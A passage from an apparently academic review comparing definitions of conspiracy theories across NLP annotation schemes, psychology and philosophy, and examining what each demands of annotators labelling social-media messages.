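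PsyCoMark's roles can also be hard to separate. For overlapping spans with different labels, Spanakis and colleagues divided the length of text the spans shared by the total length they covered. The average was 0.65 for actors and victims and 0.56 for actions and effects, where 1 means identical spans. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since a politician whom the plotters are blackmailing may be both an actor and a victim, and "they rigged the vote" describes both an action and its result.

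Spanakis and colleagues' system shows how easy it is to read more into the roles than PsyCoMark's definitions contain. They told a language model to mark nothing unless the text contained malice, a plot, a cover-up or something similar. For example, it was not supposed to mark "presented data" as an action. But PsyCoMark defines an action as what the actor is doing, and about 4,000 of its 4,100 comments have at least one marker. Since nearly half the comments are non-conspiratorial, annotators must have marked roles in roughly 1,800 or more of those.

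### What each scheme requires

The four schemes below differ most in what they require besides the roles.

| Scheme | Roles | What a text needs | Is secrecy required? | Is endorsement required? | Does an allusion to a known theory count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samory and Mitra | Agent, action, target | All three roles to form a triplet, but no verdict on the text | No | No | Only if the sentence contains a triplet |
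| Diab and colleagues | Agent, action, secret malevolent objective | A known theory or a suggested secret plan as the main point | Only if the post represents no known theory | Yes | Yes, with some support for the theory |
| PsyCoMark | Actor, action, effect, victim, evidence | No particular role, because annotators judge the whole text separately | It has no marker | The task descriptions differ | It can, since a text needs no markers |
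| Campana Piva and colleagues | Plan, secret, out-group, in-group, call to action | An identifiable plan and two groups, which may be implied | Not by the threshold | Not by the threshold | Only if the plan is identifiable |

Diab and colleagues count a text as conspiratorial if its writer supports a theory, whereas a triplet in Samory and Mitra's data may come from a supporter, a critic or someone quoting a headline. Counts from the two studies therefore measure different things, even though both teams look for an agent and an action on Reddit.

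### Endorsement

The roles alone don't show whether a writer endorses a theory. "The government made the virus to control the population" and "It is absurd to think that the government made the virus to control the population" contain the same agent, action and objective, so an annotator has to judge the whole text to tell them apart. In *Overview of the Oppositional Thinking Analysis PAN Task at CLEF 2024*, Korenčić, Chulvi and colleagues (2024) also separate marking roles from deciding whether a text is critical or conspiratorial.

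On PsyCoMark's home page, the organisers describe the decision as whether a comment "expresses a conspiracy belief", but on the task page they describe it as whether the comment is "conspiracy-related". A journalist's summary of QAnon would be conspiracy-related without expressing a belief. Spanakis and colleagues assume the task is about endorsement, and they use the term "Reporter Trap" for the mistake of treating a neutral report as support. They estimate that fewer than a fifth of the training texts discuss a conspiracy theory without endorsing it, so a program gets relatively few examples of the distinction.

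Words such as "claimed" and "reported" can help, because they attribute a statement to someone else, but believers also use them when citing a source they trust. Sarcasm is even harder to judge. One writer in Diab and colleagues' sample proposed humouring QAnon supporters by agreeing that Donald Trump was still president and running the country through the federal emergency agency, then telling them the same thing after the next election. The post repeats the theory almost in full, but the annotators recognised it as ridicule and answered no. Spanakis and colleagues suggest that the surrounding discussion or the writer's earlier posts would help with irony, but their system used neither.

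The Conspiracy Frame's threshold does not mention endorsement, so read literally, it could include a message that describes a theory to refute it. This probably matters less for the Telegram corpus, whose channels came from a list of conspiracy channels, than it would for newspaper articles.

### Allusion

Believers often refer to a theory without spelling it out, because their readers already know it. An example is the slogan "Epstein didn't kill himself", which spread after Epstein's death in a New York jail in 2019. Anyone familiar with it understands the claim that somebody powerful had a motive to have him murdered and covered it up, though none of these are in the slogan.

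Each scheme would handle these four words differently. A program that extracted triplets and ignored the negation would get (Epstein, kill, himself), which makes the supposed victim the agent and states the official account. An annotator for PsyCoMark could mark Epstein as the victim and still label the text conspiratorial. An annotator following the Conspiracy Frame's stricter rule would have trouble, because the slogan may imply the groups without implying a plan. Under Diab and colleagues' rules, the slogan would count as support for a known theory.

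Some allusions require knowledge from outside conspiracy circles. One post that Diab and colleagues' annotators labelled as a conspiracy theory says that "Dr. Strangelove was right", except that the substance is chlorine instead of fluoride. It warns that chlorine in the water is attacking people's bodily fluids. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a general believes that fluoridated water is a Communist plot. Someone who hasn't seen the film might read the post as an odd health warning, since it doesn't name anyone carrying out the attack.

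Diab and colleagues prepared their annotators to recognize allusions by giving them the list of familiar theories and at least four hours of practice. The list covered established theories and ones that were spreading at the time of the posts, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. It makes annotators less dependent on what they already know, but somebody has to decide which accusations belong on it and update it as new theories appear. It also makes labels depend partly on topic, which the scheme's designers wanted to avoid. Two posts with equally little narrative can get different labels because only one refers to a theory on the list.

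Annotators can label the Epstein slogan as conspiratorial because they know the rest of the story, but even with a list, they cannot mark a plotter or a motive that the writer left out. A program trained on the marked words therefore gets no examples of those roles from such a text.

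## How psychologists and political scientists define conspiracy theories

Psychologists and political scientists mostly want to know why people believe conspiracy theories, so their definitions describe what a believer accepts, regardless of wording. Nefes, Martínez Escobar and González-Albo (2026), in *How conspiracy theories are defined*, recorded the features of 107 explicit definitions from academic publications in English. About 84% mention deliberate action, 75% a coalition and 72% secrecy. Far fewer mention power (41%), malevolence (36%) or a contradiction of official accounts (18%).

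Nefes and colleagues counted a borrowed definition again each time someone reused it, so these percentages measure how often definitions are used. They probably also understate agreement on coalitions and secrecy, because the word "conspiracy" already implies both and some researchers may see no need to mention them.

### Secret plots that concern the public

Douglas and Sutton count a claim as a conspiracy theory only if it alleges a secret plot that concerns the public but is not public knowledge. They admit that this restriction is essentially arbitrary but think researchers should at least state and justify whatever restriction they choose. In their view, researchers who emphasise irrationality tend to include implausibility in the definition, while those who study political motives may leave it out.

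From this core they derive five further features. Conspiracy theories are oppositional, because a theory about an important plot unknown to the public must contradict what the public believes. They also describe malevolent or forbidden acts, because plotters need secrecy only if someone would otherwise stop them. The word "forbidden" leaves room for benign plots, such as the one alleged in QAnon, in which Donald Trump and an insider called Q work secretly against a Satanic cabal. The Turkish "deep state" might also qualify, since Nefes and colleagues point out that people have often portrayed it as a covert mechanism for protecting the political order.

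Conspiracy theories also attribute large events to the intentions of a few people, though impersonal causes might explain the events better. The power that believers see in these people may be imaginary. For example, some theories credit refugees or women's rights activists with influence they plainly lack.

The fourth feature is epistemic risk, which means that conspiracy theories are more likely to be false than other kinds of belief. A secret plot leaves less evidence than a committee decision recorded in minutes, and the more people are involved and the longer it lasts, the more likely someone is to reveal it. But any particular theory may be true. Lastly, conspiracy theories are social constructs that people share for a purpose, such as stirring up hatred or making money. For example, the radio host Alex Jones promotes them on a website where he also sells food supplements and bulletproof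 vests.

An annotator could look for opposition, malevolence and agency in a single text. Epistemic risk is harder to use, because it describes conspiracy theories as a class, and people also share most political opinions for social purposes.

### Conflict with official accounts

Requiring that the public not know about the plot greatly affects which claims count as conspiracy theories. Under Douglas and Sutton's definition, the claim that Al-Qaeda secretly organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 is not a conspiracy theory, because the public generally accepts it, but the claim that the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad organised them is. Judging claims by whether they are true would usually give the same answers, but psychologists' methods can't establish whether a theory is true. Douglas and Sutton acknowledge that their test is fuzzy, since it doesn't specify how many people or which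 institutions have to accept a claim.

Researchers disagree about whose account a conspiracy theory has to contradict. Many definitions refer to the official account. Douglas and Sutton object that officials spread conspiracy theories themselves, as elected leaders did when they claimed that the 2020 American presidential election had been stolen. Harris (2022), whom Nefes and colleagues quote, refers instead to "relevant epistemic authorities", meaning people with the credentials and positions to speak on the question. By that standard, a theory can still be a conspiracy theory even if it is popular and a president endorses it.

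Other definitions don't require such a conflict. In a 2018 definition that Douglas and Sutton quote, the political scientist Joseph Uscinski describes a conspiracy theory as an explanation of past, present or future events in which the main cause is a group of powerful people acting secretly for their own benefit and against the common good. He and his colleagues also set aside whether the theories are true, because they are interested in the predispositions behind beliefs. In the definition given in a University of Oslo introduction to the subject, the conspirators control the official account and cover up their work by fabricating or removing evidence. A believer can therefore attribute any missing or contrary evidence to the cover-up, which helps explain why conspiracy theories are hard to disprove.

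Conflict with an accepted account is a hard criterion for annotators to apply. The text may not mention the account it contradicts, so the annotator has to know what experts or the public believed when the writer posted it. The same claim may be a conspiracy theory one year and common knowledge a few years later.

### Patterns, agency, coalitions, threat and secrecy

In *Conspiracy Theories*, van Prooijen and van Vugt (2018) ask why people all over the world believe in conspiracies. Their definition has five ingredients, which *Injustice Without Evidence*, a later article on conspiracy theories and judgments of injustice, explains as follows:

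- **Patterns:** one thing caused another.
- **Agency:** somebody caused it on purpose.
- **Coalitions:** several people coordinated their actions.
- **Threat:** these people intend harm, or are at least deceiving others.
- **Secrecy:** they work out of sight, which makes the theory difficult to refute.

Most of these ingredients correspond to a mental ability that people need for other purposes, such as recognising patterns, detecting intentions, managing threats or noticing alliances. Conspiracy theories may be only a by-product of such abilities, but a rival hypothesis holds that suspicion of conspiracies is itself an adaptation. *The motivations and reputational consequences of spreading conspiracy theories* sets out the reasoning for this second hypothesis. Hostile coalitions killed people throughout human prehistory, and failing to notice one in time could be fatal, whereas a false alarm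 did less harm. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people will be especially quick to suspect conspiracies when their group is in conflict with another. The definition could be useful even if both hypotheses are wrong, but the second explains why it gives hostile coalitions so much prominence.

*Conspiracy theories on Twitter*, a study of posts about COVID-19, uses the five ingredients as its working definition and specifies that the threat may be to the believer or the believer's in-group. Batzdorfer's labels for posts on Voat are very similar.

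The five ingredients don't include conflict with an accepted account, so a prosecutor's well-supported case against a gang of fraudsters could contain all of them, as could the accepted explanation of the September 11 attacks.

### Conspiracy beliefs and conspiracy theory beliefs

Nera and Schöpfer (2023), in *What is So Special about Conspiracy Theories?*, argue that psychologists' usual definitions are too broad, because they cover the belief that conspirators assassinated Julius Caesar. Those that require an explanation of an event are also too narrow, because the theory that the earth is flat and the authorities are hiding it doesn't explain any particular event. Psychologists define conspiracy theories as claims about conspiracies in general, but the claims they put to participants are mostly about vaccine dangers, climate change or the origin of AIDS, so their findings may not apply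 to people who suspect a real plot on good evidence.

Nera and Schöpfer propose defining a conspiracy theory as a claim that the public is being "pervasively lied to" about some aspect of reality so that some group can pursue a harmful and self-serving agenda. The deception has to be deliberate and widespread. Believers think they encounter it in newspapers, on television and in political speeches, and they think somebody is silencing people who tell the truth. They needn't think every journalist is part of the plot, since some may be repeating the lies unknowingly. Many believers describe their change of mind as waking up.

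This definition separates conspiracy beliefs from conspiracy theory beliefs. A conspiracy belief is the belief that a group is secretly pursuing a harmful goal. A conspiracy theory belief also includes the pervasive deception. For example, someone who thinks industrial lobbies secretly influence politicians to increase their profits has only a conspiracy belief. It becomes a conspiracy theory belief if the person also thinks the media and the authorities are hiding this.

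Under this definition, a belief conflicts with official accounts if the believer thinks it does, so researchers don't have to decide who is right. Nera and Schöpfer acknowledge that this has some odd consequences. People in a dictatorship who correctly believe that the state media are lying to everyone may hold a conspiracy theory. In a country whose media blamed the Bush administration for the 2001 attacks, people could believe that too without holding a conspiracy theory. They also leave open whether the two kinds of belief have different psychological causes.

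Psychologists can ask a participant about both the plot and the deception, but annotators have only the post. A complaint about secret lobbying may not reveal whether the writer thinks the media are hiding it. The Conspiracy Frame's "secret" label would capture this belief only if the writer expressed it.

### Conspiracy mentality and single messages

Many psychologists study conspiracy mentality, the general disposition to suspect conspiracies, more than particular theories. To measure it, they ask people how strongly they agree with several statements, such as that small unknown groups have more power over world politics than heads of state, and average the answers.

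The main evidence for a general mentality is that people who accept one conspiracy theory are more likely to accept others, including unrelated and contradictory ones. According to the University of Oslo, researchers interpret this as a sign that the content of each theory matters less than an underlying belief that powerful groups are secretly pursuing sinister goals. On this view, belief in a theory about vaccines and belief in a theory about elections come from the same outlook.

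Douglas and Sutton consider this approach too individualistic, because people can believe only theories they have encountered, and their communities affect which alternatives they hear. Political loyalty also affects what people believe. American Democrats tend to believe that Republicans commit electoral fraud, and Republicans tend to believe the same of Democrats. A general mentality can't by itself explain why each side suspects the other.

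Even a good measure of conspiracy mentality would not show how to label a message. A questionnaire score averages a person's answers to several statements, which are the same for every participant, so misunderstanding one statement has little effect. A message is a single remark on a subject its writer chose. Someone with a strong conspiracy mentality may post about football, while someone with a weak one may repeat an accusation against a party they dislike. Averaging over hundreds of messages by the same person would measure the person, and each message would still need a label.

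### ConspirED: labelling habits of thought

The dataset *ConspirED* applies this psychological approach to texts. Its labels come from *The Conspiracy Theory Handbook* (2020), in which the cognitive scientists Stephan Lewandowsky and John Cook list seven traits of conspiratorial thinking. *ConspirED* merges two of these traits, overriding suspicion and a general sense that something must be wrong, because its researchers could rarely tell them apart in writing.

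They chose 41 articles from LOCO, a large corpus from conspiracy websites, and 18 from GlobalResearch, a website known for conspiracy theories. They used the LOCO articles, which cover events before 2020, as training data and the GlobalResearch articles, which date from 2020 to 2023, as test data. Two annotators with master's-level education worked on the articles for eight hours a week over 18 weeks. The annotators marked each passage that showed a trait, recorded every trait in it, chose the dominant one and wrote a short justification. One of the researchers then settled disagreements and corrected clear errors. The result was 1,974 excerpts.

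The researchers measured agreement with gamma, which corrects for chance as kappa does and gives partial credit when two annotators' spans overlap.

| Trait | What annotators look for | Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding suspicion | Extreme distrust of official accounts, including sarcasm and scare quotes | 0.55 |
| Re-interpreting randomness | Links between probably unrelated events and a larger plot | 0.49 |
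| Nefarious intent | Evil motives such as greed or hatred | 0.44 |
| Immune to evidence | Dismissal of counter-evidence, or its use as proof of the plot | 0.39 |
| Persecuted victim | The writer or the writer's group as victim or hero | 0.36 |
| Contradictory | Two beliefs that cannot both be true | −0.04 |

Overall gamma was 0.57, which the researchers call moderate. This is higher than gamma for any single trait, partly because rare traits contribute little to the overall figure. Alpha was 0.52 when another researcher relabelled a small sample of 31 excerpts without seeing the final labels.

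Some traits of people, such as holding contradictory beliefs, are hard to identify in texts. Psychologists can find out whether someone accepts two incompatible theories by asking about both, but a writer has little reason to assert both in one article. Contradictions made up only 1.6% of the labels in *ConspirED*, and annotators agreed on them no more than expected by chance.

The researchers also tested whether language models could find the traits. They averaged the F1 scores for the six traits so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. Llama 3.1 70B, the best model in the main comparison, scored 0.61 for identifying the dominant trait and 0.43 for identifying all the traits in an excerpt. The human annotators scored 0.70 and 0.62, but they had an advantage because the final labels were based on their work.

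In another test, the researchers asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to make texts sound more journalistic. The models complied without resistance for 40% of the conspiracy excerpts, compared with 20% of a set of false claims on similar topics. The researchers attribute the difference to conspiratorial framing, but length or style could also explain part of it, since the excerpts were 80–120 words long and the false claims were single sentences.

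*ConspirED* cannot show whether these traits separate conspiracy theories from other writing, because all its articles come from conspiracy sources and every excerpt has at least one trait. One example of overriding suspicion mocks the climate "crisis" by exclaiming that the sky is falling because carbon dioxide has risen from 280 to 400 parts per million. Someone who thought scientists were merely mistaken could have written this, and an annotator using the Conspiracy Frame would not call it conspiratorial because it names no plotters and no plan.

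The researchers say they label how people argue, regardless of whether they are right, but their guidelines don't fully achieve this. To recognise re-interpreted randomness, annotators ask whether the events probably happened by chance. In one excerpt, the writer reports that two vaccinated players on the West Indies women's cricket team collapsed, and sarcastically calls this another coincidence. Annotators can apply the label only if they think the collapses probably were a coincidence. With a structural definition, they would only have to decide what the writer alleges.

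### Comparison with the Conspiracy Frame

The table compares what Campana Piva and colleagues put into the Conspiracy Frame with three of the psychological definitions.

| Element | Conspiracy Frame | Douglas and Sutton | van Prooijen and van Vugt | Nera and Schöpfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plotters | An out-group | Two or more people | A coalition | One or more groups |
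| Harm | Yes | Harmful or forbidden acts | Harm or deception | Yes |
| Secrecy | In the definition but not the threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Victims | "Us" | The public, in most cases | Not specified | The public |
| Coming catastrophe | In the definition, but with no label | No | No | No |
| Call to action | Optional label | No | No | No |
| Conflict with an accepted account | No | Yes | No | Yes, in the believer's view |
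| Public interest | No | Yes | No | Implied |
| Pattern linking events | No | No | Yes | No |

The definitions agree most closely on deliberate action and harm. They also agree that a group is responsible, but psychologists mean people who coordinate with one another, whereas an out-group can be an entire population, such as Muslims or "the elites". The message need not explain how so many people could act together.

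The Conspiracy Frame goes further than the psychological definitions by treating the victims as the narrator's own group. Douglas and Sutton also think every conspiracy theory divides people into perpetrators and victims, and into those who know the truth and those who don't. But they treat these divisions as an effect of conspiracy theories, and a theory could meet their definition without any "us". They also treat action as a possible effect of belief, and the evidence is mixed. In one experiment, people who read about sinister government plots became less inclined to vote. In other studies, believers were more willing to protest, occupy buildings or vandalise phone masts. A writer who accepts a conspiracy theory may therefore see no point in calling for action.

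The Conspiracy Frame's largest omission is that it doesn't require a conspiracy theory to conflict with an accepted account. A message saying that Al-Qaeda secretly planned the 2001 attacks to kill Americans has a plan, an out-group and an in-group, so it meets the threshold, although Douglas and Sutton would exclude it. Because of this omission, annotators don't have to know what the public believed at the time. The frame also has no condition of public interest, so annotators could have to count a message that accuses a few parents of scheming to get a popular football coach dismissed.

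The Conspiracy Frame also has no label for patterns, although Batzdorfer's study of Voat found that patterns had the second-strongest association with the conspiracy label, after secrecy. The excerpt about the cricketers consists almost entirely of a pattern. It places two collapses side by side and leaves readers to infer that vaccines caused them and that someone is hiding this. An annotator looking for an identifiable plan would probably not find one.

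## Philosophers on whether a conspiracy theory must be false or faulty

Most psychological definitions leave open whether a conspiracy theory is true. Philosophers disagree about whether a definition should do this, and they often use Watergate as a test case. In 1972, people working for President Richard Nixon's re-election burgled the Democratic Party's offices, and the White House tried to cover up its involvement. The accepted account of these events is a true conspiracy theory under the minimal definition, but it isn't a conspiracy theory under the defect definition, because the evidence for it is good.

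### The case for the minimal definition

The current debate began with Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*. David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that nobody is ever justified in believing a report of a miracle, and Keeley asked whether a similar argument could rule out conspiracy theories. He defines a conspiracy theory neutrally, as a proposed explanation of a historical event in which a fairly small group, acting in secret, plays a significant causal role. He then lists five further characteristics of the theories that people ought not to believe:

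- They contradict an official or obvious account.
- The conspirators' intentions are nefarious.
- They tie together events that seem unrelated.
- The truth is a well-guarded secret.
- They rely on "errant data", meaning facts that the official account contradicts or fails to explain.

Keeley's example of errant data comes from the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Timothy McVeigh, whom a jury convicted of the attack, drove away in a car without licence plates, which seems too careless for a man who could plan such a crime. Keeley argues that even the best theory shouldn't fit all the available data, because some of the data will be wrong.

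The list fails as a test because Watergate has all five characteristics. So does the Iran–Contra affair, in which members of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to fund Nicaraguan rebels. Keeley concludes that no set of criteria can separate good conspiracy theories from bad ones in advance. He also rejects the common complaint that conspiracy theories are impossible to disprove. Scientists can demand theories that evidence could refute because nothing in nature is trying to mislead them, whereas people investigating a conspiracy may be deliberately misled, as Nixon's investigators were.

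Keeley thinks a conspiracy theory becomes unbelievable when it requires too much distrust. One theory about the Oklahoma City bombing holds that the federal firearms agency knew about the plot and hid its failure to stop it. The FBI investigated and reported no such thing, so believers have to add the FBI to the conspiracy, and then the journalists who must have noticed. The theory becomes less plausible with each addition. Using this test means following how a theory develops over months or years, so an annotator could rarely apply it to a single message.

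In *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom Revisited* (2022), Pigden defends a still simpler definition, on which a conspiracy theory is any theory that posits a secret plan by a group to influence events by partly secret means. The plan needn't succeed or stay secret. History books and news reports are full of such plans, including coups, assassinations and bribery, so anyone who thinks these sources are broadly reliable believes many conspiracy theories. Anyone who thinks they are mostly fake presumably believes that somebody conspired to fake them. Pigden concludes that only people with no opinion on public affairs can avoid being conspiracy theorists.

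The argument is valid, but it depends on the definition of "conspiracy theory", as Pigden acknowledges. Someone who reserves the term for faulty theories can accept all his historical examples and still deny being a conspiracy theorist.

His argument about political consequences is harder to avoid. If people had refused to investigate or believe conspiracy theories, the reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein could not have pursued Watergate, and Nixon would have escaped punishment. Pigden thinks politicians exploit this attitude. When asked in 2005 about a leaked memo that seemed to show President George W. Bush had proposed bombing Al Jazeera's headquarters, the British prime minister Tony Blair talked dismissively of "conspiracy theories". Yet Blair's own foreign policy relied on theories about conspiracies, including the true theory that al-Qaeda had planned the attacks of 11 September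 2001 and the false theory that Saddam Hussein had hidden weapons of mass destruction from inspectors. Pigden suspects that people like Blair apply the term only to accusations against recent Western governments.

Other philosophers share the worry about power but propose different remedies. Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, argues that the term "conspiracy theory" is ambiguous. People use it both for any theory about a conspiracy and as an insult, so they can dismiss a well-supported accusation without examining it. He considers this unjust to the accusers and would rather drop the term. Lee Basham and M R. X. Dentith would keep the term but stop using it as an insult. They point out that the official account of the September 11 attacks is itself a conspiracy theory, although politicians and the mainstream media don't call it one. Dentith and Keeley,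 in *The applied epistemology of conspiracy theories*, call it "a mug's game" to try to separate acceptable theories from unacceptable ones with a simple rule.

### The case for the defect definition

Supporters of a defect definition also accept that conspiracies happen. *Is there anything wrong with “conspiracy theories”?* (2023), an essay on the philosopher Maarten Boudry's website, explains how they can reject conspiracy theories as a class and still believe the accepted account of Watergate. They use the term only for theories that allege a conspiracy and also have a problem, such as contradicting the relevant experts or being immune to counter-evidence.

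Scholars who treat conspiracy theories as false or faulty disagree about what is wrong with them. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule (2009) restricted their discussion to false theories because they wanted to know how governments could counter them. Quassim Cassam (2019) capitalizes "Conspiracy Theory" to distinguish faulty theories from other theories about conspiracies, and is particularly interested in how the faulty ones are used as political propaganda. Giulia Napolitano (2021) defines a conspiracy theory as a "self-insulated" belief in a conspiracy, meaning one held in a way that protects it from counter-evidence.

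Coady accuses Sunstein and Vermeule of using "conspiracy theory" sometimes for false and harmful theories and sometimes for any theory about a conspiracy, so that objections to the first kind seem to apply to all. Dentith argues that a definition restricts which examples researchers study. For instance, researchers who study only false theories can't find out whether people who suspect real plots reason differently. Duetz (2022), in *Conspiracy Theories are Not Beliefs*, objects that if a conspiracy theory is a kind of belief, as Napolitano defines it, the same claim can be a conspiracy theory when a stubborn person believes it and not when an open-minded person does. Duetz prefers the minimal definition.

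The main argument for including a defect in the definition is that it matches how people use the term, which the minimal definition doesn't explain. Histories of Julius Caesar's assassination, Watergate and the September 11 attacks all describe conspiracies, but according to Cardiff University's *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology*, nobody calls them conspiracy theories, because the historical record supports them.

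Pigden demands that any rival definition cover most of the theories that people call conspiracy theories and exclude most of the accepted ones. The journalist David Aaronovitch defines a conspiracy theory as an unnecessary assumption of conspiracy where other explanations are more plausible. Pigden argues that this definition fails the test because it excludes many of Aaronovitch's own examples, where the best explanation of the events is another conspiracy. For example, the alternative to the theory that the American government organised the September 11 attacks is that al-Qaeda did, which is also a conspiracy. A definition that only required a theory to be poorly supported by evidence would avoid this objection.

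Such a definition is still hard to apply to Watergate as it looked in 1972, when the evidence for the now-accepted account was only beginning to emerge. If a defect means falsehood, the reporters' suspicions were never a conspiracy theory, but nobody could be sure of that yet. If it means poor evidence, an early suspicion might have qualified, while a later, better-supported version would not. Supporters can reply that people can still investigate a poorly supported suspicion under their definition. That answers the charge that the definition would have stopped Woodward and Bernstein, but not Pigden's complaint that officials can use the label to discourage an investigation before the evidence has been gathered.

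### Experiments on what people mean by the term

In *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?*, Napolitano and Kevin Reuter (2021) tested how ordinary speakers use the term. They first asked 50 people for three conditions that something must meet to be a conspiracy theory. Three coders independently sorted the answers, and by their counts between 66% and 74% of participants gave negative evaluations, such as "untrue", "far-fetched" or "crazy". Only four people mentioned a conspiracy, although 11 mentioned a cover-up. The low count for conspiracies is weak evidence that people don't consider them necessary, because participants may not have bothered to repeat a word already in the name.

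Another 101 people read that Maria had described a theory either as a conspiracy theory or as a scientific theory, and rated her attitude towards it from −3 (negative) to 3 (positive). The average rating was −1.06 for "conspiracy theory" and 1.29 for "scientific theory". The researchers also collected 68,640 Reddit comments and counted the adjectives directly before "conspiracy theory". Of the 50 most common, 25 were negative, 17 neutral and 8 positive. For "theory" alone, only 6 were negative. These results show that people think badly of conspiracy theories, but not that a theory must be bad to count as one. People also often write "corrupt politician", although a politician doesn't have to be corrupt.

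The last two experiments address this problem by asking people to apply the term to particular claims. In one, 161 participants read a conversation in which Luke says that the Incas didn't build a famous temple. He says that either aliens or another people, the Chancas, built it. He also says either that the Incas destroyed the evidence or that everyone once knew the truth and the evidence was lost over time. His friend Anna calls this a conspiracy theory, and participants rated how well the term fit, again from −3 to 3.

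When Luke credited aliens and said the evidence was lost, the average rating was 1.25, so participants accepted the term even though he alleged no conspiracy. They rejected it for the Chancas story when the evidence was lost. A cover-up raised the ratings for both stories, which suggests that a conspiracy makes the term more fitting but isn't necessary. The researchers concede that some participants may have imagined a cover-up that the story didn't mention.

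The other experiment used a scenario based on Watergate but set in Argentina in the 1980s. After a break-in at a political party's building, people claimed that the president had ordered the crime and tried to cover it up. Every version included this claim, but versions differed in whether it was true and whether most Argentinians now believed it. The 163 participants then said whether they would call it a conspiracy theory. On average, they said no if the claim was true and yes if it was false, regardless of what most Argentinians believed.

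This is the best evidence for a defect definition, but it has two weaknesses. First, participants learned whether the claim was true but nothing about the evidence for it. Napolitano and Reuter presume that people take a false claim to be poorly supported, which the experiment didn't test. Second, they report that public acceptance had no significant effect (p = 0.130), but the test statistic they give (F = 6.10) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.015, which researchers would normally call significant. One of these numbers must be wrong, so public acceptance may have mattered, though much less than truth did.

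In a follow-up study, *Conspiracy Theories Are Not Theories*, Reuter and Baumgartner examined the verbs in 12,973 phrases from Reddit comments. Verbs of spreading, such as "push" and "peddle", made up 52% of the classified verbs before "conspiracy theories", compared with about 10% for "theories" and 9% for "fan theories" (fans' guesses about books and films). Reuter and Baumgartner conclude that people treat conspiracy theories more like rumours than like theories, and suggest calling them "conspiracy stories" or "conspiracy narratives".

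### Replies to the experiments

Basham has claimed that only some academics, politicians and journalists consider the term negative. He cites a 2016 study by Michael Wood, who found that calling a claim a conspiracy theory didn't make people believe it less. Napolitano and Reuter answer that Wood's participants read about a growing political scandal, which made the claim seem plausible whatever its label. They add that Wood's finding is a problem for Basham's side, because politicians can't easily use the label to discredit a true accusation if it doesn't reduce belief.

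Supporters of the minimal definition can also reply that they are proposing a technical term, so ordinary usage doesn't matter. Dentith takes this approach because a neutral term lets researchers ask whether belief in conspiracy theories is rational without assuming the answer. According to the philosopher Hill, Pigden can't make the same reply, because he uses the term as ordinary people do and argues that they are mistaken about conspiracy theories.

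Matthew Shields (2023) raises a political objection, urging caution about refining concepts that people mainly use to dominate others. Even if most speakers use "conspiracy theory" as a criticism, it doesn't follow that researchers should. The experiments can show what the term means to their participants, English speakers recruited online, but not which meaning would best serve research or public debate.

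Napolitano and Reuter recommend two terms. "Conspiracy theory" would refer only to theories with specified defects in their evidence or reasoning, and "conspiratorial explanation" would cover any theory that involves a conspiracy. This would remove the ambiguity that worries Coady if people kept to the distinction.

### What each definition requires of annotators

Suppose someone writes that a company secretly paid scientists to hide the dangers of its product. Under the minimal definition, an annotator can label the message a conspiracy theory without finding out whether the claim is true. The disadvantage is that an accurate history of the tobacco industry would get the same label, as would many court reports and much investigative journalism.

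Under a defect definition, the annotator needs information from outside the message, and the kind of information depends on the defect:

- **Falsehood:** what the company actually did.
- **Poor support:** what evidence was available when the writer posted the message.
- **Self-insulation:** how the writer would respond to evidence that the company was innocent.

A message occasionally reveals a defect, for example by treating the lack of evidence as proof of a cover-up. *ConspirED* has a label for this, but many messages make an accusation without discussing evidence. Annotators would have to research these accusations or leave the messages unlabelled. Labels based on falsehood could also need correcting later. For example, an annotator in the mid-1980s might well have marked the first claims about Iran–Contra as false.

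Like the minimal definition, the Conspiracy Frame does not require a conspiracy theory to be false. But it also requires harm and two opposed groups, and its threshold omits secrecy, which is essential to the minimal definition.

Yet Campana Piva and colleagues use language that suits a definition of conspiracy theories as false or faulty. They associate these theories with "Information Disorder" and a "fractured sense of truth", and describe efforts to reduce their harm to society. The labelling rule covers true and false accusations alike, but the reasons for wanting to detect them mostly concern false ones. This resembles the ambiguity that Coady criticises in Sunstein and Vermeule. Many of the accusations in the Telegram corpus may well be false, given the channels they come from, but the annotation doesn't establish how many.

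### The Justice Department announcement

The first example in the few-shot prompt that Campana Piva and colleagues wrote to test language models shows what this can lead to. A few-shot prompt gives a model several messages with the correct answers before asking it to label a new one. The example reproduces a US Justice Department announcement that it was seizing 32 internet domains used in a Russian government influence operation. The operation relied on influencers, paid advertisements and "cybersquatted" domains, whose names imitate those of other websites.

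The model answer labels the message conspiratorial. It marks driving internet traffic to these domains as the plan, "Russian government" as the out-group and "U.S." as the in-group, but marks no secret. Its confidence is 0.83, the highest of the four conspiratorial examples. The next highest, 0.80, is for a message that accuses a "Jewish German Government" of harming its citizens and calls the Holocaust a hoax.

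The definitions give different verdicts on the announcement:

| Definition | Is it a conspiracy theory? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pigden's minimal definition | Yes | It alleges a plan to influence events by partly secret means |
| Keeley's neutral definition | Doubtful | It reports a hidden operation but doesn't use it to explain a historical event |
| Defect definition based on falsehood or poor support | No, if the department's evidence is good | The annotator would have to check that evidence |
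| Defect definition based on self-insulation | It depends on the believer | The same announcement could convince both open-minded and stubborn readers |
| Conspiracy Frame's threshold | Yes | It describes a plan that is Russia's fault and harms the United States |

A definition that requires conflict with an official account would also exclude the announcement, at least in the United States. The same claim could count as a conspiracy theory in Moscow, so Pigden's objection to such definitions applies.

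The model answer treats the announcement itself as conspiratorial, since its explanation mentions only the Russian operation and all the marked words concern that operation. The label could be an error if it were based on something else in the message, such as a comment by the channel's owner. Owners of Telegram channels often add comments to the news they repost, and another example in the prompt quotes a report about fast-track sentencing for rioters, followed by a complaint about "illegals".

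This label is correct by the study's threshold, which requires a plan but not secrecy. It is harder to reconcile with the study's fuller definition, which includes secrecy and a coming catastrophe. It also conflicts with the researchers' description of conspiracy theories as sceptical of official discourse, since a Justice Department announcement is official discourse. The threshold is therefore broader than the idea it is supposed to capture.

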